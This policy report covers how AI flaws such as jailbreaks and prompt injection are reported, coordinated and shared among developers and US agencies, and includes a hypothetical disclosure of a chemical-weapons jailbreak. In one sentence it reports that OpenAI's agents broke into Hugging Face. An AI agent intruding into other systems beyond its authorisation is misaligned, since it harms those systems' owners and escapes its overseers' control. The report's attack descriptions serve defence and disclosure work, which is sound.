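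The experts disagreed about how much information a report form should require. Finders wanted the form to be short, while the people who received reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Developers need to know the model's version and whether the finder used the website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms had a field only for the model's name.

FLARE-AI is a free online form that starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so a "yes" to the third question stops the ordinary submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required.

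Finders can then download the report or have the system send it to the developers, coordinators and incident databases they choose. The report is machine-readable, so recipients don't have to retype it. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, so there is less to steal. Some of the organisations that helped design it have committed to receiving its reports. Those that helped with the design include CERT/CC, MITRE, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

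FLARE-AI covers only part of a coordinator's work. It can notify several developers of a flaw, but someone else has to check the report, negotiate an embargo and decide what to publish. A body that did those things would have to store working examples of attacks and protect them. There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found. These trials helped the designers remove confusing wording but could not show what happens after a report arrives.

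A better form also cannot make a company accept a report. Piao and colleagues sorted companies into three groups by their attitudes to AI flaws: those that clearly explained what they accepted, those that said nothing and those that restricted reports. Model developers were the most likely to mention AI flaws. Many companies that build products on other people's models used generic policies that did not mention such flaws, so a report about a flaw in a product may reach staff who have no procedure for handling it.

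### Does ordinary vulnerability disclosure fit AI?

Bieringer and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Software catalogues list newly discovered weaknesses, but nearly every AI model is vulnerable to known kinds of attack. The paper therefore proposes recording which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, so that developers can test for those first.

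*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the related question of whether people should presume AI systems are vulnerable and not bother to disclose new flaws privately. The answer depends on the form of the knowledge, since a new working example may help attackers even when every specialist already knows about the general weakness.

Bieringer and colleagues also expect far more incidents than in software, because an attacker may have hundreds of ways to alter an input to an AI system. A company's engineers, lawyers and press officers may all work on the response to a serious software flaw, but they could not do so for every altered input that succeeds. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the cause may lie in training data, in a model from another source, or in code. The importance of a flaw also depends on how people use the model. Confusing red with green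 matters much more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.

Bieringer and colleagues' most practical objection is to the usual practice of repairing a flaw before publishing it, since a complete repair may not exist. They suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them together in "disclosure datasets". Developers could then prepare for the next release instead of responding to each input separately, and could use the time to limit access or add other protections. This would reduce the work, but a batch of working examples would also be useful to attackers. They do not say how to keep a batch from people who would misuse it, so a coordinator would probably have to restrict access to the most dangerous inputs.

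Outsiders may be unable to reproduce flaws in confidential models. For these flaws, Bieringer and colleagues propose identifying the underlying cause and demonstrating it on a public model. Other developers could then test their own systems. The proposal works only if the cause is identified correctly, which they admit may be impossible.

Participants in the 2022 workshop were more optimistic about extending existing procedures, but they recognised many of the same difficulties, including uncertainty about what counts as an attack. For example, a person wearing sunglasses may defeat a facial recognition system without intending to.

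The two groups disagree less than the phrase "doomed to fail" suggests. Both accept that developers may only partly repair a flaw. *Mind the Gap* and *FLARE-AI* both call for reports with more detail about the model and its use than a software catalogue normally needs. Bieringer and colleagues also reuse existing tools, such as the documents developers publish to describe their models, and want an independent third party to oversee reporting and advise those affected.

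Existing coordinators have also shown that they can handle some AI flaws. After the security company Skylight Cyber found a flaw in Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC issued a public notice in 2019, but the flaw did not receive a CVE identifier. CERT/CC has since coordinated other machine-learning cases and published lessons from them. These cases support the workshop's view on receiving reports and notifying companies, and Bieringer and colleagues' view on cataloguing.

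It is still unclear how to verify flaws in confidential models, whether a coordinator could handle the volume of reports, and when to publish a flaw that nobody can fully repair. Academic publishing habits make the last question harder. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) warned of a clash if researchers posted a machine-learning flaw online overnight and it turned out to affect a widely used product. Security teams would expect time to prepare, but the researchers might never have thought of their paper as a vulnerability report.

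### An invented report, day by day

In a hypothetical case, a university team finds an input that makes four AI models answer chemical weapons questions that their safeguards should block. Three of the models run only on their developers' servers, and the fourth is open-weight. The team sends its finding to an independent coordination body that uses features of both designs.

On day 1 the team fills in a standard form, naming the models and versions, describing the effect and stating that it hopes to present a paper in three months. It leaves the models' dangerous answers out of the form and sends the input separately through a secure channel. In O'Brien and colleagues' design, the developers and a government office would both receive the report at this point. With FLARE-AI the team chooses the recipients, so it could leave the government out.

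The team's legal position also differs between the two proposals. Longpre and his coauthors rely on promises from the companies, and in this case one of the four companies has made none, so that company could close the team's accounts. O'Brien and colleagues want protection in law but describe it mainly for companies and whistleblowers. Congress would have to decide whether it also covered a university team with no contract with any developer.

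From day 2 to day 4, the body's staff verify the report. They run the input many times, and a chemist judges whether the answers would really help someone. The input works on all four models. In the government design, a working group led by the Department of Homeland Security would judge the answers and could compare them with classified information. A disclosure centre that only routed reports would leave each developer to test its own model, and would need something like the DEF CON panel to settle the matter if a developer denied the problem.

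On day 5 the body sends the input to all four developers at the same time. It proposes a 45-day embargo, CERT/CC's usual limit. Businesses that run their own copies of the open-weight model also need a warning, but there are too many of them to trust with the input, so they get a general description and advice on extra filters. A disclosure centre could reach the businesses that subscribed to the model's tag. A government coordinator would work mainly through its working groups, which are less likely to include small businesses.

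On day 7 the body tells the Department of Homeland Security what the flaw does and which models it affects. It withholds the input because officials do not need it to warn chemical suppliers about suspicious orders. The two designs differ most at this step. In the government design, the department would have been working on the case for several days and could have asked for the input. In a disclosure centre, it would be one subscriber among many and would hear about the flaw only if it had signed up for the right tag or the finders had selected it.

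One developer adds a filter on day 9, and a second does so on day 20. A third replies that unwanted answers are not a security flaw, but adds a filter on day 34, after the body says that its notice will describe each company's response. The open-weight developer releases a safer version on day 41, though thousands of people still have the old version.

The body must also decide when the embargo should end. O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible, so officials might ask for an extension while chemical suppliers improve their checks. FLARE-AI gives more weight to the finders' plans, since finders state on its form when they intend to publish. In the invented example, the body refuses an extension because the three closed models now have filters and waiting longer would not recall any copies of the fourth.

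On day 50 the body publishes a general description of the flaw, credits the team and lists what each developer did. It withholds the input because the input still works on old copies of the open-weight model. Researchers can apply for managed access to study it.

The team could still publish the input. The reporting duty in O'Brien and colleagues' design falls on developers, so it would not stop a university from publishing. Under the safe harbour proposal, the team would be free to publish, but a company might argue that the team had broken established disclosure practice and lost its protection. Someone other than the company would then have to decide whether the team had acted in good faith. The team avoids that dispute by presenting its paper on time without the input.

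## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Six large AI developers already exchange jailbreaks and other attack findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025. The channel serves some of the functions that researchers have proposed for a coordination body, but only those six developers can use it, and nearly all the information about its results comes from the Forum.

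### The parties and what they share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Its mandate was to create secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Both had to show that they were developing or deploying frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and that they had a record of building safety measures into them.

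At first, the Forum handled individual cases. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks Anthropic published and OpenAI's reports on malicious activity. Over about a year, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share more routinely. On 28 March 2025, it announced that every member had signed the information-sharing agreement.

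The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share information about who is responsible and what methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

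If Microsoft's testers found a jailbreak that also worked on Meta's model, they could send Meta the working example as vulnerability information. If a criminal group was using the jailbreak, they could also send details of the group as threat information.

The Frontier Model Forum published the permitted uses of shared information in its May 2026 issue brief. A member may use what it receives to:

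- detect threats and build up intelligence about attackers;
- make model development safer, for instance by generating training data that closes a known safety gap;
- prepare plans for responding to incidents;
- design safety and security evaluations;
- strengthen safeguards against known attacks;
- carry out safety research;
- write internal safety policies and procedures;
- monitor for unauthorised access and misuse; and
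- find and repair flaws in its own systems.

A company that receives a rival's jailbreak may therefore test its own model with it, but the nine uses do not include showing customers that the rival's model failed. The brief does not explain how the Forum would detect a breach or what would happen to the member responsible.

### Intellectual property and antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from colluding, for example by fixing prices or jointly shutting out a rival. Competing companies therefore take some legal risk when they exchange technical information about their products, even if they only want to repair a flaw. They may also reveal trade secrets, because a useful description of a jailbreak can show how a company's safeguards work.

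The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law. Its public accounts give little detail beyond the three categories and the permitted uses. Allowing companies to use a rival's information only for safety probably helps with both problems, since it gives them less opportunity to copy the rival's product or coordinate prices with it.

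More than a year after the members signed the agreement, their lawyers evidently still had questions about what the companies could share. In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, the Forum's executive director said companies needed clear guidance on what security information they could share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also wanted agencies to explain when the public could obtain information that a company had given them voluntarily.

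### Why the scope is narrow

The Forum intended the agreement for serious risks to national security and public safety, particularly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams at each company that are working on the same problem, so they receive material they can use and are more likely to keep taking part. Meserole made a similar argument to Congress, warning that important signals could get lost in a growing volume of technical information.

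A short list of subjects is also easier for lawyers to approve and makes members less likely to exchange business plans by accident. But it leaves unclear whether the agreement covers attacks that do serious harm on a smaller scale. For example, a flaw that exposes users' private conversations fits the wording of the first category but may fall outside the agreement's purpose, so members could reasonably disagree about whether to share it.

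### What the Forum reports about the first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

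The most informative of these claims is that members exchange jailbreak collections. A leaked collection would be dangerous, so the exchange suggests that members trust the channel with more than general warnings.

In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. These benefits are self-reported, and the Forum gives no example of a flaw that one member repaired because another had warned it. It also does not say how many reports members sent, how long repairs took, or how often a member refused to share something, so it is impossible to tell whether all six companies contribute regularly or one or two supply most of the material.

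Some secrecy is necessary, but publishing totals and average repair times would not help an attacker. Google's Project Zero has published such figures for software flaws. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the two critics of current jailbreak reporting, called for companies to use the Forum's channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. The May brief promised further updates over the coming months, but by 10 September the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no newer account of the results.

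### Indirect evidence from outside tests

No outsider appears to have audited the channel. Independent tests of members' models are a weak substitute for an audit. They can show whether members have similar safeguards, which might be expected if the companies share attacks and defences.

In July 2026 Gleave's organisation published one such comparison in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. They found 249 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where finding a working one cost roughly $278. They found none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost of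 finding one above $14,200.

All three companies belong to the Forum, and FAR.AI says that other developers had already built defences against the techniques that worked. Membership evidently did not make the three models equally well defended. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was several months older than the other two, so the test partly compares different generations of models. Google may also have received useful warnings but given the repairs a low priority, which would be Google's failure rather than the channel's.

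The security company Gray Swan tested how well models resist prompt injection and got a different ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models were close behind. Neither test could isolate the effect of the agreement. That would require records of when a member received a warning and what it then changed, which only the Forum and its members hold.

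### Sharing information about copied models

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to give it similar abilities, often far more cheaply. Companies distill their own models to make smaller versions. They call it adversarial distillation when an outsider distills a model without permission.

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. They wanted to detect and stop these attempts and identify who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Unnamed sources said the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

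The companies have a large commercial interest in this work. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI developers billions of dollars in profit each year. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the companies as protecting their "commercial edge" against cheaper Chinese competitors.

Copied models also raise safety concerns. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, warns that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole warned Congress that hackers working for a foreign state could use its companies' improved models to attack the United States, and that if a developer released a copy openly, criminals anywhere could use it without safeguards. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that some copied models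 could have military uses and that companies cannot solve the problem alone.

The size of the danger is harder to establish. Bloomberg noted that the three developers had not shown how much of China's AI progress depended on distillation. Commercial competition also influences which copying people object to. In April 2026 the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that researchers' use of distillation was largely seen as legitimate, provided they were not trying to build models that competed with the company whose model they used.

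The same information can serve both safety and commercial interests. If OpenAI identifies a group of accounts that is copying its model, Google can block the same group, which may keep an unsafe copy out of circulation and also protects Google's sales. The safety argument is weakest when the copy has good safeguards and the main objection to it is its lower price. In that case, the members would be acting together against a competitor, which is closer to what antitrust law forbids than sharing jailbreaks would be.

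Bloomberg did not say whether the companies shared this information under the 2025 agreement. Copying could fit the agreement's "threats" category if it involves unauthorised access, but members may use what they receive only for safety and security. Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". The Forum could reduce suspicion by stating when it treats copying as a danger to the public and by keeping purely commercial complaints out of the channel.

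The work on copying also makes it harder to share warnings across borders. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and some flaws in American models probably affect theirs too, so their engineers would need the same warnings. But the forum's members are investigating Chinese developers, which gives these companies little reason to trust the forum and its members little reason to admit them.

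### Plans to expand the channel

In its February 2026 update, the Forum said it planned to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also planned to create further channels for governments and other interested parties where needed, and to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement and exploring what to share with governments.

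The Forum had not announced any outside participants by 10 September. In June, Meserole named the same six members and said all of them were parties to the agreement. He told Congress that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the US government. A warning sent through one of these channels reaches officials, but other companies learn of it only if someone passes it on.

An incident that summer showed why members also needed a common way to judge a jailbreak's severity: the finder, the developer and the government can all have the details quickly and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 and that the US government then restricted exports of the model. Customers lost access for three weeks. Anthropic considered the flaw minor,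 and Techzine agreed, partly because less capable models could find the same security holes. It is unclear from the Forum's published updates whether Amazon used the sharing channel.

Anthropic soon published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November 2026 the Forum released its own preliminary version, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

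- how much capability an attacker gains;
- how wide a range of capabilities the jailbreak unlocks;
- how easily an attacker can put it to use; and
- how easily someone could discover it.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether those ratings match real differences in risk. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December 2026. The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, so members still lack an equivalent for biological or chemical weapons.

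Three members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were meanwhile planning a separate organisation. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was modelled on FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulator, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. FINRA works under a federal regulator, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. A private body without that backing would depend on developers choosing to follow its standards, much as the Forum depends on them choosing to share.

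### Criticisms and the Forum's answers

The closed membership leaves out companies that may need warnings most. Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four models in FAR.AI's test, comes from xAI, which is not a member. The testers found 448 universal jailbreaks in it, and finding one cost only about $58. The Forum says it began with its members because they work at the frontier and build the technical solutions. Requiring a safety record may also reduce the risk of leaks, since a careless recipient could expose every member. But this requirement can exclude a developer because its safeguards are poor, and people can then use that developer's model for whatever the members' models refuse to do.

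Independent researchers have no seat either, although the Forum's mandate includes civil society. A researcher who finds a transferable flaw can tell one member and hope that it alerts the others. Outsiders have some influence over how members judge jailbreaks through the comment period on the rating framework, but they cannot access the exchange or submit findings to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearing house would accept reports from outsiders all year and notify every affected developer at once. It would also publish how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

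In his testimony, Meserole argued that policymakers would get faster and better results by building on existing relationships than by creating entirely new channels. This is a good argument for keeping the Forum's channel, because its members have already done the legal work and begun to exchange sensitive material. It is less persuasive as an answer to researchers and companies that have no such relationship. Meserole said he would not advocate specific policies, and the Forum has a policy against lobbying, but the Forum would benefit if Congress followed his advice.

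Finally, the agreement is voluntary. The Forum argues that companies share less when they fear legal consequences, and it told a government workshop in May 2026 that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Keeping the agreement separate from mandatory reporting may encourage candour, but a member could also use the others' findings while withholding its own most embarrassing flaws. Without figures on contributions, neither the public nor Congress can tell whether that happens.

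## Federal channels in the United States

Since January 2025 the federal government has announced several channels through which companies can share knowledge about AI and security. No law requires companies to join them. The channels deal with two kinds of flaws, those in AI systems, such as jailbreaks, and those that AI tools find in other software, such as a bug in a bank's payment program. The Treasury Department's Gold Eagle clearinghouse works on the second kind, so it does little for someone who wants to report a jailbreak.

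| Channel | Lead | Main subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (January 2025) | CISA | Incidents and flaws in AI systems | Voluntary guidance |
| AI-ISAC (proposed July 2025) | Department of Homeland Security | Threats to AI security in critical infrastructure | Unclear whether it has opened |
| Gold Eagle (July 2026) | Treasury | Flaws that AI finds in other software | Established |
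| Early access to new models (2026) | NSA, Treasury and CISA | Cyber capabilities of unreleased models | Framework agreed but unpublished |
| Super Intelligence Force reporting system (October 2026) | A defence undersecretary | Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks at AI companies | Planned |

### The CISA playbook and the AI-ISAC

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on 14 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The agency wrote it with the companies and foreign agencies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, drawing on two exercises in 2024 that involved about 150 specialists. The playbook has checklists for reporting an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and explains what CISA will do with the report.

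Suppose someone plants instructions in a document that make a hospital's AI assistant leak patient notes. The hospital could send CISA a description of the attack, name the affected product and use a Traffic Light Protocol label to limit who else sees the report. CISA could then contact the developer and warn other users of the assistant without naming the hospital. The playbook does not require the hospital to report the attack.

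Six months later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The AI-ISAC would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking.

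The ISAC model dates from a 1998 presidential directive that encouraged each critical industry to set up its own centre. Banks opened theirs the following year. Most ISACs are non-profits that companies join voluntarily and support through fees. When a member bank notices a new kind of intrusion, it sends the details to the centre's analysts, who check them, remove the bank's name and warn the other members. This arrangement works well when members run similar systems and face the same criminals.

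An AI-ISAC would have a more mixed membership. Power companies and hospitals use AI systems but usually cannot repair the models. If an attack works on a maintenance assistant, a power company mainly needs to know what to switch off or restrict, while the developer needs a working example of the attack. A centre that sent everyone the same material would either tell the developer too little or give the working example to hundreds of organisations that cannot use it to make repairs.

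It is unclear whether the AI-ISAC has opened. The administration's next major order on AI security, in June 2026, does not mention it and puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for many of the same infrastructure companies. Federal funding for an ISAC can also end. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding the ISAC for state and local governments, and that ISAC then began charging its members.

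### Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The administration named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle.

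The order gives the clearinghouse three tasks. It coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities so that teams do not unknowingly search the same code, it finds and confirms vulnerabilities, and it decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute the patches. For example, if an AI company's model found 200 possible flaws in a program that many banks use, the clearinghouse could check whether another company was already examining them, discard the false alarms and get the most urgent patches to the banks first.

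These tasks suit flaws that a programmer can patch. The order does not define "software vulnerabilities", so officials might include flaws in AI products. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the clearinghouse more broadly, as a place to centralise information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats". But the order does not mention jailbreaks or tell the clearinghouse to test models' safeguards. Jailbreaks are still connected to software flaws, because a jailbreak can let an attacker use a capable model to find the kind of flaws Gold Eagle tries to repair.

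The Congressional Research Service also identified practical weaknesses. The order relies on money Congress has already approved, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. A federal store of unrepaired flaws and sensitive details about models would attract attackers. Security experts made the same objection to the EU's 24-hour reporting rule, but Gold Eagle also handles flaws nobody has exploited yet, so a leak could do more damage.

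### Early access to new models

The order's third section directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. The partners would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days come before this first limited release, they may end well before the public can use the model. Some developers already had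 separate testing agreements with CAISI.

Early access could help the government find a jailbreak while the developer still controls every copy of the model. The Congressional Research Service thought the review might reveal vulnerabilities and routes to misuse sooner. It also thought dangerous models could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, the threshold was too narrow, or the review was too short. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about how they train and test their models.

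The order states that nothing in its third section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model, so officials cannot use the order alone to turn the framework into a licensing system. But the government keeps its powers under other laws. It restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, only days after its launch, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. Developers deciding whether to show officials a weakness now know that the government can take a model off the market without a licensing law.

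The government has not published the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials showed companies the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let them copy or photograph it, so attendees largely had to rely on memory. They left with questions about who would review the models and how to tell whether a model was covered. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that advanced models cause before release.

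Smaller developers have even less information. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Small and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, although finding a flaw before release matters most for open-weight models.

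Secrecy is easier to justify for the classified test than for the procedure, because a developer could train a model to score below a known threshold. Because the procedure is secret, an outside researcher cannot learn from it where to send a finding or who will receive it. The order also offers researchers no safe harbour, although it directs prosecutors to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

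### What the 2015 Information Sharing Act protects

Companies that share security information risk lawsuits, antitrust claims and the release of their reports to competitors or journalists. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. It covers sharing between companies as well as with the government. The Act is separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

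The Act applies to two kinds of material. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe a threat, such as a method of getting past a security control. A "defensive measure" is something that detects or stops a threat. A company that shares either one under the Act's conditions receives several protections:

- People generally cannot sue the company for sharing the information.
- Competitors can exchange the information without breaking antitrust law, as long as they do not use the exchange to fix prices or divide up a market.
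- Federal and state agencies do not have to release it in response to public-records requests.
- Sending a document to the government does not waive the legal privilege that keeps a company's communications with its lawyers confidential.
- Agencies generally cannot use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities, although they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules.

Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies on these questions, adds in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) that the Act overrides conflicting state laws. The firm credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies. Investigators eventually shared information from that case with 80 other countries.

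To receive these protections, a company must first remove personal information about specific people that it knows is not directly related to the threat, as Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late?* explains. For example, a developer that shares a log of a jailbreak might have to delete a user's medical history from the same conversation. The article also quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Act had contributed positively to sharing between the government and others. The finding does not establish how many attacks the sharing prevented.

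Protection from lawsuits over reports to the government depends mainly on using a system that the Department of Homeland Security runs. There are exceptions, such as reports that a regulated company makes to its own regulator. In the Act, Congress let the president add a second system at another agency, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. A new reporting channel at the Treasury or the Pentagon does not automatically offer everything that the Homeland Security system does.

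### Does a jailbreak fall under the Act?

The flaws that Gold Eagle handles fit the Act's definitions easily. Whether an attack on an AI system fits them depends on what the attack does. The Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information. Planted instructions that make an AI assistant send out private emails defeat such a control, so a description of the attack should count as a cyber threat indicator.

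A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon is a harder case because it steals no private data and leaves the developer's computers running normally. A company could argue that the jailbreak damages the system's integrity because the model no longer behaves as its developer intended. But the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and a user who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer may have done only that.

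A jailbreak that gets a model to help with a cyberattack falls between these cases. Developers share it partly to protect the computers an attacker would target, which is close to the Act's purpose, but the safeguard it defeats is a rule about what the model may say. Jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons lack that connection to protecting computers, so the Act is least certain to cover them, even though they are among the most dangerous. This uncertainty may help explain why the Frontier Model Forum's director asked Congress for guidance on antitrust law.

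Even on a generous reading, the Act covers only the sharing of information and does not excuse how someone obtained it, so outside researchers would still need a safe harbour for the testing itself.

Congress could settle the question by adding jailbreaks to the Act's definitions. Its February 2026 extension of the Act changed only the expiry date, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes. A pending House provision would define AI in the Act and address the use of AI for cybersecurity, but a definition of AI would not by itself make a jailbreak a cyber threat indicator.

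### Short extensions and the December deadline

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, and Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026. After a second brief lapse, a February law extended it to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively to the original expiry date. This protected companies that shared information during a lapse, but they could not have relied on that protection when they decided to share.

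In September 2026 Congress extended the Act again, through December, as part of a temporary funding law, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A long renewal had support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, had held it up. He wanted any renewal to address his concerns about free speech. In July, industry groups had warned House leaders that, according to the administration, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act.

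The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would keep the Act in force through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to preserve the section. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, because a vote to start had failed in July over issues that included military action against Iran.

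The November elections made the bill's future less certain. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicted that Democrats would take control of both chambers in the next Congress. Paul would then lose his committee chair, which might make a long renewal easier in 2027 but would come too late for a 2026 deadline.

No renewal had been reported by 4 December. Congress was then negotiating another temporary funding law, which would run until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. Like the September funding law, it could include a short extension of the Act, which would be the fourth. If the Act lapses instead, companies can still share information, but their lawyers will have to judge each exchange without the Act's protections.

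### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

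The accord's signatories include xAI and Nvidia, which are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon and Microsoft, which are. The reported commitments cover how each company supervises its own models, and none requires a company to tell its competitors or the government about an attack. An auditor might still notice that a developer had failed to act on a serious jailbreak report.

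Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed that by the end of 2026 it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter other computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

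These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promises. The controls mainly address AI systems that attack others, and less directly the people who attack AI systems. OpenAI's agents carried out the first kind of attack when they broke into Hugging Face. At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The government is already judging the danger of some dual-use findings from AI companies.

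### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". It could examine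 jailbreaks under all three headings.

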